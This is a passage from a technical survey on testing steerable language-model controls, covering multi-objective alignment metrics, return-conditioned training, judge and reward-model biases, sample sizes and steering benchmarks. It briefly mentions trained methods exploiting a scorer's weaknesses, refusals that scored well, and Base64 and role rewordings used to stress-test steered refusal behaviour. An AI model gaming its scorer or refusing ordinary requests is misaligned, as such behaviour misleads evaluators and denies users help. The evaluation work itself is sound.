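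In another test, Lee and colleagues changed the objectives named in the prompt. They asked a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humour and helpfulness, and a model trained on humour and helpfulness to balance harmlessness and helpfulness. Each model covered most of a front, over a range four to five times as wide as an untrained model's. MAESTRO had therefore learned something general about following stated weights, although only one objective was new each time because helpfulness appears in both pairs.

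When Lee and colleagues rebuilt MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B, its Pareto front stayed collapsed through four passes over the data. They attribute this to their own set-up rather than to the method, because the original paper used a larger model, trained all of its parameters and trained for longer.

### A high hypervolume with almost no control

LambdaMix gives a model one LoRA adapter for each objective and adds the adapters in proportion to the user's weights. Rewarded Soups similarly combines specialists, but trains them separately. LambdaMix trains its adapters together and samples new objective weights during training, so each adapter learns from responses that the mixture produced.

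Karouzos and Aletras report two simple measures that the other papers lack. Span is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest average score in the sweep. A reversal is a step between neighbouring settings at which an objective's weight rises and its score falls. With eleven settings there are ten steps for each objective, so a model that ignored the weights would show about five reversals by chance. These are their results for Qwen3.5-9B, with helpfulness first in each pair:

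| Model | Hypervolume | Spans | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93, 1.98 | 1, 0 |
| LambdaMix trained only at 0.5/0.5 | 0.820 | 0.12, 0.17 | Not reported |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30, 0.38 | 3, 2 |
| MOC | 0.710 | 0.19, 0.15 | 6, 4 |
| Panacea | 0.691 | 0.16, 0.12 | 5, 5 |
| Untrained model | 0.685 | 0, 0 | None possible |

The version trained only at equal weights has spans less than a tenth of LambdaMix's, so its control has almost no effect. Yet its hypervolume is 94% of LambdaMix's and higher than that of every other method Karouzos and Aletras tried on this model and task. A paper that reported only hypervolume could have presented this version as the best steerable model available.

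MOC and Panacea reversed about as often as a model that ignored its setting would. This may be due more to the set-up than to the methods themselves. Karouzos and Aletras rebuilt both in a shared training system with a default learning rate of 0.000001 and 500 updates, while Panacea's own experiments used a learning rate of 0.002. In their results, Panacea's hypervolume is barely above the untrained model's, which suggests it had hardly learned anything. A fairer comparison would tune each method separately, as Lee and colleagues did for Panacea's learning rate.

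A wide span doesn't show that a control works well either. On a task that combined maths problems with formatting instructions, a method that routes between separate adapters had an accuracy span of 0.77 on the largest model, against 0.48 for LambdaMix. The extra range was all at lower accuracy, and LambdaMix had the higher hypervolume. As the weight on accuracy went from 0 to 1, LambdaMix's accuracy rose from 47% to 95% and its compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%, with no reversals.

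These measures are fragile on the smallest test set, which had only 111 comments. It came from a third task, which asked models to rewrite comments so that they revealed less about the writer. For the 9-billion-parameter model with weights in the prompt, the whole span on this quality was 0.009, or one comment. Any drop larger than a millionth counts as a reversal, so one changed verdict can add a reversal.

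### Recurring gaps

Hypervolume, sparsity and spacing all leave out the weights that produced each point, and so does a plotted front unless its points are labeled. He et al. print the weight on every marker, an easy addition that lets readers check whether the points follow the order of the weights.

A sweep over two objectives has only one trade-off, so it can't show whether raising one weight would disturb the balance between other objectives. Lee and colleagues plot a front for three objectives, but they report their four metrics only for pairs. They also sample only 13 settings, compared with 66 in *Bone Soups*. Karouzos and Aletras leave more than two objectives to future work.

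Reporting only averages can hide reversals on individual prompts, as an example from Karouzos and Aletras shows. They asked LambdaMix about manipulative marketing at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the answers scored 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8 for harmlessness. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 should have made the answer less harmless, but it made it more harmless. Averaged over the whole test set, the same model had no reversals in harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras took one response per prompt at each setting, always choosing the most probable token, so their data can't show how much responses vary within a setting. Zhong and colleagues do better by plotting the full distribution of rewards at several settings, and He and colleagues use point size to show the standard deviation in one of their plots.

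Most of these papers score a control with the same reward models used to train it. He et al. say that human evaluation would be stronger evidence, but they follow the standard practice of using reward models because these learn from human preferences. The yogurt refusals show the risk of relying on those scores. The MATO method avoids this problem because it never trains on a reward model, and *MATO* notes that the trained methods are more prone to exploiting a scorer's weaknesses. Karouzos and Aletras partly avoid it in the maths task, where a fixed rule checks each answer against the correct one.

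The amount of training required explains some of these choices, especially why few papers include baseline models trained separately for each weight. Karouzos and Aletras trained separate models at only five weights, which took 160,000 training responses, compared with 32,000 for LambdaMix. In *MATO*, the separately trained models took 144 hours to train, and Rewards-in-Context took 3.4 hours. The other gaps would take much less work to close, because labelling points and counting reversals require no new responses, and a second reward model only has to score the existing ones.

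## How conditional-training papers test their controls

Papers on conditional training have often tested only one setting, the label for the best output, whereas papers on multi-objective alignment usually test many. Testing one label makes sense if the goal is just to train a better model, but it leaves the other settings untested.

### From returns to attribute scores

The method began with agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent's return is the total reward it earns in an episode, such as one game. Two lines of work from 2019, Upside-Down RL and reward-conditioned policies, replaced trial and error with imitation. They labelled episodes with their returns, trained a model to predict the actions that went with each return, and then asked it for a high one. Decision Transformer (2021) did this with the architecture used for language models, learning from a fixed set of recordings.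 Its label is the return still to come:

remaining target = requested return − reward earned so far

*RvS* (2021) describes a variant whose label is the average reward per step. If an episode ends early, the missing steps count as zero, so a robot that runs well and then falls over gets a low label.

The Decision Transformer paper tested intermediate settings by plotting the achieved return against the requested return for several games and simulated robots. It reported a strong correlation on every task.

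The first language-model versions tested their controls less. Quark (2022) has a model write many texts, scores them, sorts them by score into groups of equal size, and puts a tag for its group in front of each text. The model trains on the tagged texts, then writes new texts under the top tag, and the cycle repeats. A tag therefore gives a text's rank within the current pool, and the scores it corresponds to change as the pool improves. The main results use only the top tag.

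Korbak and colleagues also ran their main tests with the "good" marker. Those tests measure how well the model avoids bad text, which is what the researchers wanted. To find out how much the marker itself contributes, a tester would run the same model with the "bad" marker too.

SteerLM (2023) came closer to offering a set of adjustable controls. A model trained on human ratings assigned its labels, which are scores from 0 to 9 for attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity. The main comparisons with other chatbots used fixed scores chosen to produce good answers, and separate demonstrations varied toxicity and humour.

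### Why asking for a score need not produce it

Suppose an agent's recordings contain two choices, each taken half the time. One is a sure payment of 6. The other is a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. A model that learns these recordings perfectly follows Bayes' rule:

P(choice | return) = P(choice) × P(return | choice) / P(return)

| Requested return | Probability of gambling | Average achieved return |
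|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |

Every recorded 10 came from the gamble, so a request for 10 makes the model gamble. But a 10 also required luck, which the model can't reproduce. A request for 0 makes the model gamble too, so the highest and lowest settings produce identical behaviour. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the model has already learned the recordings perfectly.

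Paster, McIlraith and Ba made this argument in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) and proposed changing the label. Their method groups episodes in which the agent behaved alike and labels each episode with its group's average return. In this example, all the gambles would get the label 5. A request for 5 would then produce the gamble, a request for 6 would produce the sure payment, and the average return would match the request in both cases.

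With the original labels, there may be no request that gets good results from the model. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two choices, each of which earns a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the better choice earns a 1 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the recordings, while the worse one earns a 1 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each then accounts for half of the recorded 1s, so a model asked for 1 picks between them evenly and averages 0.5. Always making the better choice would average 0.9.

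There is less of this kind of luck when a language model writes a single answer. Adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text, and a fixed reward model always gives that text the same score. If the language model had learned its data perfectly, requesting a score of 7 would produce texts that score 7.

Chance matters again when people provide the labels. Suppose half of the variance in ratings comes from the quality of the answer and half from chance, such as which rater saw it, and both follow bell curves. Answers rated 2 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1 point better than the mean. If a model asked for 2 points above the mean imitates those answers perfectly, new raters will on average score it only 1 point above the mean. The slope of achieved against requested scores is 0.5, so noisy labels alone can produce the compression described earlier.

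Real models also learn imperfectly, and may associate a score with other traits that usually accompany it. If the highly rated answers in the data tend to be long, asking for higher quality may mostly produce longer answers.

### When the requested return is guaranteed

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return conditioning works under three conditions, given unlimited data and perfect learning:

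- Coverage: from every starting point, at least a share c of the recorded episodes earn the requested return.
- Near-determinism: at each step, an action has its usual result except with a probability of at most ε.
- Consistency: the request falls by exactly the reward earned, as Decision Transformer's remaining target does.

If an episode has H steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, then

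average requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε(1/c + 2)H²

When ε is 0, the agent's average return never falls short of the requested return. When ε is above 0, the guarantee weakens quickly as the requested return becomes rarer in the recorded episodes. For a ten-step episode in which one action in a thousand has an unusual result, the average shortfall is at most 0.4 if half of the recorded episodes earned the requested return. If only 1% did, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10.

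For language models with a fixed scorer, the near-determinism condition is easy to meet, but the coverage condition is hard because the share c applies to each starting point, which here is a prompt. A dataset may contain thousands of harmless answers but none to a particular kind of dangerous question.

### Requests that are rare or absent in the data

With finite data, rare returns cause problems even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a small problem in which every ordinary positive return is more common after a bad first action than after a good one. Requesting such a return steers the agent towards the bad action, and only requests for very high returns steer it towards the good one. The number of episodes needed to observe those very high returns grows as 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps per episode, so a 20-step problem requires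 about ten billion episodes.

They found the same weakness in a simulation. A point moved around a plane, and the recordings came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. The goal, in the middle, gave a reward of 1 per step. When a ring around the goal gave a reward of -1 per step, almost any walk that reached the goal lost more in the ring than it gained at the goal, so the recordings contained few if any positive returns. The return-conditioned agents never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, because they could then learn which way to go from ordinary returns.

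Training data are less likely to cover a request for several scores at once than a request for one. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the Bayes formula to a list of returns. The formula multiplies an action's usual probability by how often the action led to the requested combination, then divides by how common that combination was overall. The paper concludes that setting each return to the desired value can solve problems with several objectives. But if the combination never occurred in the data, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, so the data don't determine the behaviour and the result depends on how the network generalises.

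High scores on several attributes rarely occur together in training data. In a dataset of 100,000 answers where 5% have the top score for helpfulness and 5% have the top score for brevity, about 250 would have both if the scores were independent. If the two attributes conflict, there may be none. Five attributes scored from 0 to 9 make 100,000 combinations, which is an average of one answer per combination. A sweep that changes one attribute and holds the others fixed can therefore reach settings with few or no training examples after a step or two, so a tester should report how many examples lie near each setting.

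### Plotting requested against achieved returns

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, tried to fix the mismatch between requested and actual returns. A transformer weights each part of its input with an attention score, and the scores sum to 1. In Decision Transformer, nearly all of the attention went to the agent's situation and little to the requested return. On one simulated robot, the agent earned far more than requested at every target. Their version, RADT, processes the requested returns separately, so the network has to use them.

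They tested seven evenly spaced targets between roughly the bottom 5% and the top 5% of returns in each dataset, with the lowest target rescaled to 0 and the highest to 100. These are mean absolute errors, averaged over four robots or four games:

| Recordings | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, an agent's training history | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Robots, a medium and an expert agent | 17.3 | 8.9 |
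| Robots, a medium agent only | 28.5 | 20.0 |
| Atari games | 67.2 | 21.0 |

RADT reduced the error by 45% on the robots and 69% on the games. (The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, which look like the share of the error that remained.)

An agent that ignored the request and always returned 50 would have an error of 28.6. Decision Transformer did no better on recordings from a single medium agent, where coverage is likely to be poorest. On such recordings of the running robot HalfCheetah, RADT barely reduced the error, from 36.9 to 36.3. The rescaling exaggerates these errors if the agent's returns were all similar, because a small miss then covers much of the scale.

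Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, retested Decision Transformer and RADT on a wider range of requested returns, from the lowest to the highest in the benchmark. They also introduced Q-Align DT, which estimates the future return of each action and penalises the model when a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimate. They measured root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. The error averaged 21.4 for Decision Transformer, 18.6 for RADT and 9.0 for Q-Align DT across nine datasets.

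On HalfCheetah's training history, RADT had an error of 50.2, much worse than Decision Transformer's 30.9. In its own paper, RADT had an error of only 1.8 on the same robot and type of recording. The two tests use different scales and measures, but the range of targets probably explains most of the difference. Tanaka and colleagues requested returns that the recordings contained, while the wider sweep includes many that the recordings lacked. An error of 50 is worse than RADT would get by always achieving the midpoint of the range, which suggests that it failed to follow unfamiliar requests.

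The wider sweep also penalises agents for missing targets they couldn't reach. Q-Align DT's best score on this dataset was 57.1. If the targets run evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that hit every target up to 57.1 and scored 57.1 on all higher targets would have an error of 16.2. Q-Align DT's error was 17.8, so nearly all of it could come from targets beyond its ability. Decision Transformer's best score was 36.6. Perfect tracking up to that score would give an error of 29.1, and scoring 36.6 whatever the target would give 31.8. Its actual error was 30.9, and we can't tell from that figure which of the two behaviours it resembles. Testers should report errors separately for targets inside and outside the achievable range.

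Testing only the top setting would have given a very different ranking. QT, a method that pushes the agent towards the most valuable actions, had an average best score of 89.8, compared with 76.2 for Decision Transformer. But its average error over the sweep was 34.2, worse than the 28.9 of an agent that always returned 50. QT is a good choice for someone who always wants the highest return, but its control hardly works.

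Intermediate settings can be useful in themselves. Yang and Zhang had models run the simulated HalfCheetah robot at particular speeds, a task the models had not been trained on, by converting each speed into a requested return. A score of 0 would be close to perfect. Q-Align DT scored −142 and Decision Transformer scored −765.

### Obedience in Controllable Preference Optimization

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, brought requested levels into the alignment of language models. They first trained Mistral 7B on answers labelled with levels of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They then trained it to prefer one existing answer over another, according to a score that includes obedience. For a quality the user has set, an answer loses points for its distance from the requested level:

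−λ × |rated level − requested level|

For any other quality, it earns its rating. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and weighted the qualities equally.

They tested all five levels of helpfulness, which is more than most earlier work on language models had done. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10:

| Requested helpfulness | Labelled examples only | Ordinary preference training added | Obedience score added |
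|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 |

Training on labelled examples gave a weak control, and ordinary preference training nearly erased it. With the obedience score, the control's range was about fifteen times as wide as with ordinary preference training. The steps are very uneven, though. Moving from 2 to 3 adds 3.21 points, while moving from 4 to 5 adds 0.05, so settings 4 and 5 are effectively the same.

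To measure calibration, a tester needs to convert levels from 1 to 5 into ratings from 1 to 10. If the levels are evenly spaced, with level 1 as a rating of 1 and level 5 as a rating of 10, the slope of achieved against requested ratings is 0.23 for labelled examples alone, 0.05 after ordinary preference training and 0.71 with the obedience score. Most of the remaining error is at level 5, where the model falls 3 points short, perhaps because it can't write better answers.

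The other two qualities provide less evidence. The honesty scores were 5.36, 6.86, 6.32, 8.34 and 8.80, with a dip at the middle level. Harmlessness had only two levels because the safety data labelled answers as either harmful or harmless.

The obedience score can also favour answers that miss the request. If a user requests a helpfulness of 3 and leaves honesty open, an answer rated 3 on both qualities scores 0 + 3 = 3. An answer rated 5 on both scores −0.5 × 2 + 5 = 4, despite missing the requested helpfulness by 2. The low ratings at levels 1 and 2 suggest that this effect didn't dominate training, but it could when good qualities tend to occur together. The score also applies only to answers that other models wrote. As in Kim and Khalid's work on emotional tone, the model can only learn to prefer the closest answer available, however far that is from the request.

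Side effects on the other qualities were large. With helpfulness set to 5, the model averaged 7.11 for helpfulness and 3.37 for harmlessness. With harmlessness set to 5, it averaged 4.09 for helpfulness and 7.30 for harmlessness. The headline average of 7.69 over three qualities takes each quality's score from the setting that requests it. None of those settings averaged more than 6.71 by itself, which was also the average for the best competing method trained on the same data. The 7.69 average is fair for users who pick the right setting for each question, but no single setting can produce all three scores.

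### Risk as the setting

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the requested score with a risk level. At a level of 0.2, the model should maximize the average quality of the worst 20% of its responses to each prompt. At 1, it should improve the average of all its responses, so lower levels are more cautious. Unlike the methods above, this method uses reinforcement learning at a range of risk levels, so the model learns from the results of its own responses rather than from labels on existing ones.

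The test covers intermediate settings well. Liu and colleagues trained at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, tested at the four levels in between, and drew 64 responses to each prompt. These are the results for a small model, Pythia-70M, on a safety task, where higher is safer:

| Risk level | Untrained model | One model trained at 0.1 | Separate model for each level | Risk-conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
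| 0.2 | −2.83 | 8.48 | 8.58 | 8.54 |
| 0.4 | −2.66 | 8.68 | 8.73 | 8.71 |
| 0.6 | −2.60 | 9.06 | 9.10 | 9.08 |
| 0.8 | −2.38 | 9.14 | 9.21 | 9.19 |

The risk-conditioned model almost matches the separate models, which serve as the baseline for each setting. But the rise down each column isn't evidence of control, because the untrained model's average rises too. Each row averages a larger share of the responses than the row above, and the added responses are better.

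An appendix fixes this by always scoring the worst 20% of responses while changing the setting. The score was 8.42 at a setting of 0.12, rose slightly to 8.55 at 0.16, and then fell steadily to 6.12 at 0.46. This is much better evidence that the control changes behaviour, and that it does so in the intended direction, apart from the small initial rise.

It is less clear what a user gains by raising the level. The single model trained at 0.1 can't be adjusted, yet its scores are within 0.06 of the risk-conditioned model's in every row, which is less than the variation between training runs. On another task, writing positive film reviews, the control gained more at a level of 0.8 (0.90 against 0.79), though that difference is also within the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues suggest higher levels for casual conversation and creative writing, where too much caution makes answers less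 helpful or less varied. The safety task measures only harm, so it can't show whether higher levels improve answers in these ways.

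## Designing the test: scorers, baselines and sample size

A tester who sees the results before choosing the settings, prompts and measures can make almost any control look good. The safer order is:

1. Write down what the setting promises: which quality it changes, over what range, and whether the number is a weight, a target or a strength.
2. Choose the settings, prompts and scorers, and the smallest difference that would matter to a user.
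3. Run every prompt at every setting, several times each.
4. Score the responses without showing the scorer the setting.
5. Report separate results for direction, calibration, coverage and collapse.

In step 4, if the setting is part of the prompt, the tester should delete it before scoring. A judge that reads "Be 80% harmless" may score how well the answer fits that line instead of how harmless it is.

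### Settings and prompts

Five settings are a sensible minimum. If a control does nothing, the average scores at three settings will still fall in the right order one time in 6, compared with one time in 120 for five settings. A few settings should be values not used in training.

Comparing several steering methods requires measuring each one across its full range of strengths. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tested six methods at the same 12 strength values, from 0 to 6, but each method defines strength in its own units.

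The prompts shouldn't elicit the behaviour under test by themselves. In a test of enthusiasm, for example, a question about celebrations will get enthusiastic answers at any setting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by rewriting each question towards a related but different concept. If the tester first has to search for a steering strength that works, the prompts for that search should be separate from the test prompts.

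The tester should also decide beforehand how to handle refusals and broken output. Chang and colleagues dropped refusals, endless repetition and text unrelated to the source, which removed at most six responses from any test. That is reasonable for a rewriting task, but in a test of harmlessness it could remove the responses that show the control working.

### Four baselines

| Baseline | What the tester runs | Explanation it can rule out |
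|---|---|---|
| No setting | The same model and prompts, without the setting | The model behaves this way anyway |
| Shuffled labels | The same responses, with their settings reassigned at random | The pattern is due to chance |
| Untrained model | The starting model, given the same words | The model could already follow the request |
| Per-weight models | A separate model trained for each weight | No better outcome was available |

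The run without a setting also shows the model's default level of the quality. If the default matches the top setting, the control can only turn the quality down. A model that had a weight in front of every training prompt may behave oddly without one, so it helps to add a second run with an irrelevant line in place of the weight. For a control that adds a vector, the equivalent is a run with a random vector of the same length.

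The tester shuffles the settings within each prompt thousands of times, which takes almost no compute because it reuses the scores. If 12 of 9,999 shuffles produce a range at least as wide as the real one, the p-value is 13/10,000, or 0.0013. Shuffling can't detect a biased scorer, though. If the top setting produces longer answers and the scorer gives longer answers higher scores, the real range will be much wider than the shuffled ones.

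The untrained model is an important baseline because current models already follow many plain instructions, though the one Lee and colleagues tested barely responded to the weights in its prompt.

Per-weight models are the compute-intensive baseline. Based on the GPU time that Lee and colleagues report, three would take about 28 GPU hours. A tester with enough compute for only three should train them at weights where the steerable model seems to repeat its outputs, because comparing the models there can distinguish a collapsed control from a correct one.

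### How a scorer can produce a false curve

Suppose a helpfulness control makes answers longer without adding useful content. Across five settings, the answers grow in equal steps from 100 words to 300. If the scorer adds 0.4 points for every 100 words, measured helpfulness rises by 0.2 at each step, and the control passes the test of direction with a perfect rank correlation.

Biases of this kind are common in current reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a short correct answer averaging 171 words and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. All five failed. An older model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalised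 them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the usual bias towards length.

The same paper found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". A control that makes a model more candid about uncertainty could therefore appear to make its answers worse when it has changed only their phrasing.

Language models used as judges have similar problems. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was always a tie. The bias score for markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, was the share of verdicts for markdown answers minus the share for plain prose, and it ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of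 the time.

The score for preferring longer answers over shorter ones ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts and could be chance. The judges are also older models, and a tester needs to check the judge the test will use.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose average score stays the same when a surface feature of a response changes but its facts and logic do not. To check the judge in a steering test, the tester should vary the features that the control itself changes. If answers get longer as the setting rises, the tester pads some short answers with filler and has the judge score them again.

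A common alternative is to adjust the scores statistically for length. This can remove a real effect, because a more helpful answer often has to be longer. Padding avoids the problem by changing only the length.

A test needs more than one scorer, ideally with different faults. If a curve rises under one reward model that favours length and another that penalises it, length alone can't explain the rise. Two models from the same developer may share their biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also warns that reward models rely on several correlated features, so a scorer that passes the length check may still be biased towards formatting or flattery. At least one reward model should have played no part in training. Lee and colleagues exposed the weakness of Rewards-in-Context by rescoring with such models.

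A test should score outputs with a fixed rule whenever a rule can measure the quality being steered. Chang and colleagues chose fixed formulas so that errors would come from the model under test instead of the evaluator, then checked that a language model could detect the same changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measured a switch from English to Chinese by the share of Chinese characters in the output, and supported this with a judge that rated 800 pairs of responses without knowing which was which. A rule can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a formality formula that counts parts of speech misses sarcasm.

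### Correcting a judge with human ratings

People are slow and expensive, but a small human sample can correct a large automatic one. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea. A judge scores everything, people rate a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is on average:

corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's score − human score)

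*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for yes-or-no ratings, and gives its variance. One part of the variance shrinks as the number of judged responses grows, and the other shrinks as the number of human ratings grows. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 over 1,500 responses, the first part contributes a standard error of 0.05. If the gap between judge and human has a standard deviation of 1 over 100 ratings, the second contributes 0.10. More automatic scoring would hardly help here, but increasing the human ratings to 400 would halve the larger error. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), choosing which kinds of response people rate can narrow the interval further.

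In a steering test, the tester has to correct the judge's scores separately at each setting. A judge that scores 0.6 points too high at every setting leaves the steps between settings unchanged, but one that scores 0.2 too high at the lowest setting and 1.0 too high at the highest adds 0.8 to the control's measured range. A single overall correction would leave that error in place.

Length can bias human ratings too. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that length is a dominant style factor in large-scale public voting on chatbots. Length probably has less influence when raters are asked a narrow question, such as whether the answer contains the steps the user needs, than when they are asked which answer is better.

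### How many responses

The number of responses depends on the smallest step the tester wants to detect. Let d be that step, measured in standard deviations of the score. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

independent responses. For a step of 0.1, that is about 1,570, and for a step of 0.2 it is about 390.

Small samples can also make a working control appear to fail. If a control's true average score rises by 0.1 at each step, a test with 100 responses per setting will still measure a fall at any given step 24% of the time, or about once per five-setting sweep on average. With 1,570 responses per setting, the chance is about 0.3% per step.

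Even 1,570 responses per setting are too few if every step has to be significant. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting each of the four steps, its chance of detecting all four is about 41% if the tests are independent, and lower in practice because neighbouring steps share a setting. A test for an overall upward slope through the five settings needs only about 79 responses per setting. But the slope can be positive even when one step goes the wrong way, so the tester still needs the step-by-step comparison.

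Using the same prompts at every setting reduces the number, because the differences between easy and hard prompts cancel. If ρ is the correlation between scores at two settings for the same prompt, the requirement becomes

n = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a step of 0.1, this is about 785 prompts when ρ is 0.5, and 314 when it is 0.8.

Adding new prompts improves a test more than adding responses to the same prompts, because a control may work better on some prompts than on others. If the true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.32, a test with 20 prompts has a standard error of at least 0.07, even with a million responses to each, so it can't reliably detect a step of 0.1. The tester still needs several responses per prompt to recognise a mixture of extremes or count real reversals on individual prompts. With 1,600 responses, it is therefore better to collect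 four for each of 400 prompts than 80 for each of 20.

### Resampling prompts and training runs

Formulas like these don't exist for every measure. The bootstrap gives an interval for any of them, including hypervolume and regret:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the responses to those prompts, at every setting.
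3. Recalculate the measure.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Step 2 preserves the pairing. Drawing individual responses instead would treat four answers to one question as four independent pieces of evidence, which would usually make the interval too narrow.

Testing a claim about a training method requires several models trained from different random seeds. In each bootstrap round, the tester draws seeds with replacement as well as prompts, and applies the same drawn prompts to every drawn seed's model. With few seeds, the resulting interval is too narrow. If nearly all the variation comes from training, the bootstrap interval is only about 63% as wide as the standard t-distribution interval with five seeds, and about 37% as wide with three. With so few seeds, reporting each seed's result is better. A buyer testing one finished product doesn't need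 multiple seeds, because the claim is about that model alone.

### New prompts and new wording

A control may work only on prompts like those used to build it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tested a vector meant to make models readier to act. The paper tried the vector on four further benchmarks, comparing the same examples with and without steering and correcting for the number of significance tests. The vector had a significant effect on all four for Qwen3-8B, so testing that model alone would have suggested that the vector transfers. But the effect was significant on only one benchmark for Qwen3.5-27B, and on two benchmarks every steering strength tested impaired Mistral-24B's ability to tell when it should act.

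Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, changed the wording around the questions. They chose one strength for each method and model on separate data and kept it for every test. The questions were multiple choice and covered eight behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. A method has to pass three gates:

- Control: the average probability of the target answer is at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy rises by at least 0.05, and the effect varies little between questions.
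- Utility: accuracy on general benchmarks falls by no more than 0.02.
- Robustness: under the worst change of wording, the probability of the target answer stays at 80% or more of its original value.

The changes included giving the model a role, labelling the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B, translating the question into Chinese, and encoding it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. For refusal, Ding and colleagues report gate results for two methods on four models. Of the eight combinations, none passed the control gate, four passed the utility gate and one passed the robustness gate.

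The robustness result is weaker than it looks. These are the probabilities of the target answer for contrastive activation addition, which builds its vector from the difference between average activations:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, in Base64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
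| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

All four models ended up close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options. Only Gemma 7B passed, because it started with the lowest score and so kept the largest share of it. Perhaps these small models couldn't read Base64 at all, in which case the test provides little evidence about steering.

Wording can also raise the score. Giving Llama 2 13B Chat a role lifted its probability from 0.75 to 0.86, though the role might have done the same without the vector. Both problems have the same solution, which is to run the unsteered model under every new wording and measure how much of the effect remains:

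share of effect kept = (steered − unsteered, new wording) / (steered − unsteered, original wording)

Most accuracies come in steps of 0.02, which suggests 50 questions per behaviour. If so, a method needs only three more correct answers to reach the required accuracy gain of 0.05. For every method, the clean results for Llama 2 7B Chat on hallucination are identical to those on another behaviour, corrigibility, probably because of a copying error.

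*FaithSteer-BENCH* evaluates each method at a single strength, so it can't show whether a whole scale works. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* first sweeps across strengths, then fixes one to test generalisation and dependence on the training data.

### Finer requests

A control that works for a broad request may fail for a precise one. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, SteerEval, to measure this. It covers three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), each at three levels of detail. For example, the model should be more enthusiastic at the first level, use celebratory emphasis at the second, and include the word "hooray" at the third. Each level in each domain has eight concepts with 30 test questions apiece, or 2,160 in total.

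GPT-4.1 mini scored every response from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. These are averages over the three domains for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Request in the prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
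| Vector from principal components (PCA) | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| Vector from average differences (DiffMean) | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

(The paper's own averages for the vectors are lower, such as 2.76 and 0.07 for DiffMean at the first and third levels, probably because they include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns.)

At the first level, the two best vectors match a plain request. At the third, DiffMean does no better than no steering, and the trained vector does much worse than the request. A researcher who tested only broad concepts could have concluded that vectors work as well as prompts.

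How Xu and colleagues chose the strengths may explain part of the drop. They searched for the best strength for each concept using five validation questions. For most third-level concepts, the best strength found was 1, the lowest in the published tables for DiffMean and PCA. We would expect this if no strength produced the word and stronger ones only damaged the text. In their case study, the concept score often stayed low even when they steered hard enough to hurt the rest of the answer, so a better search might not have helped much.

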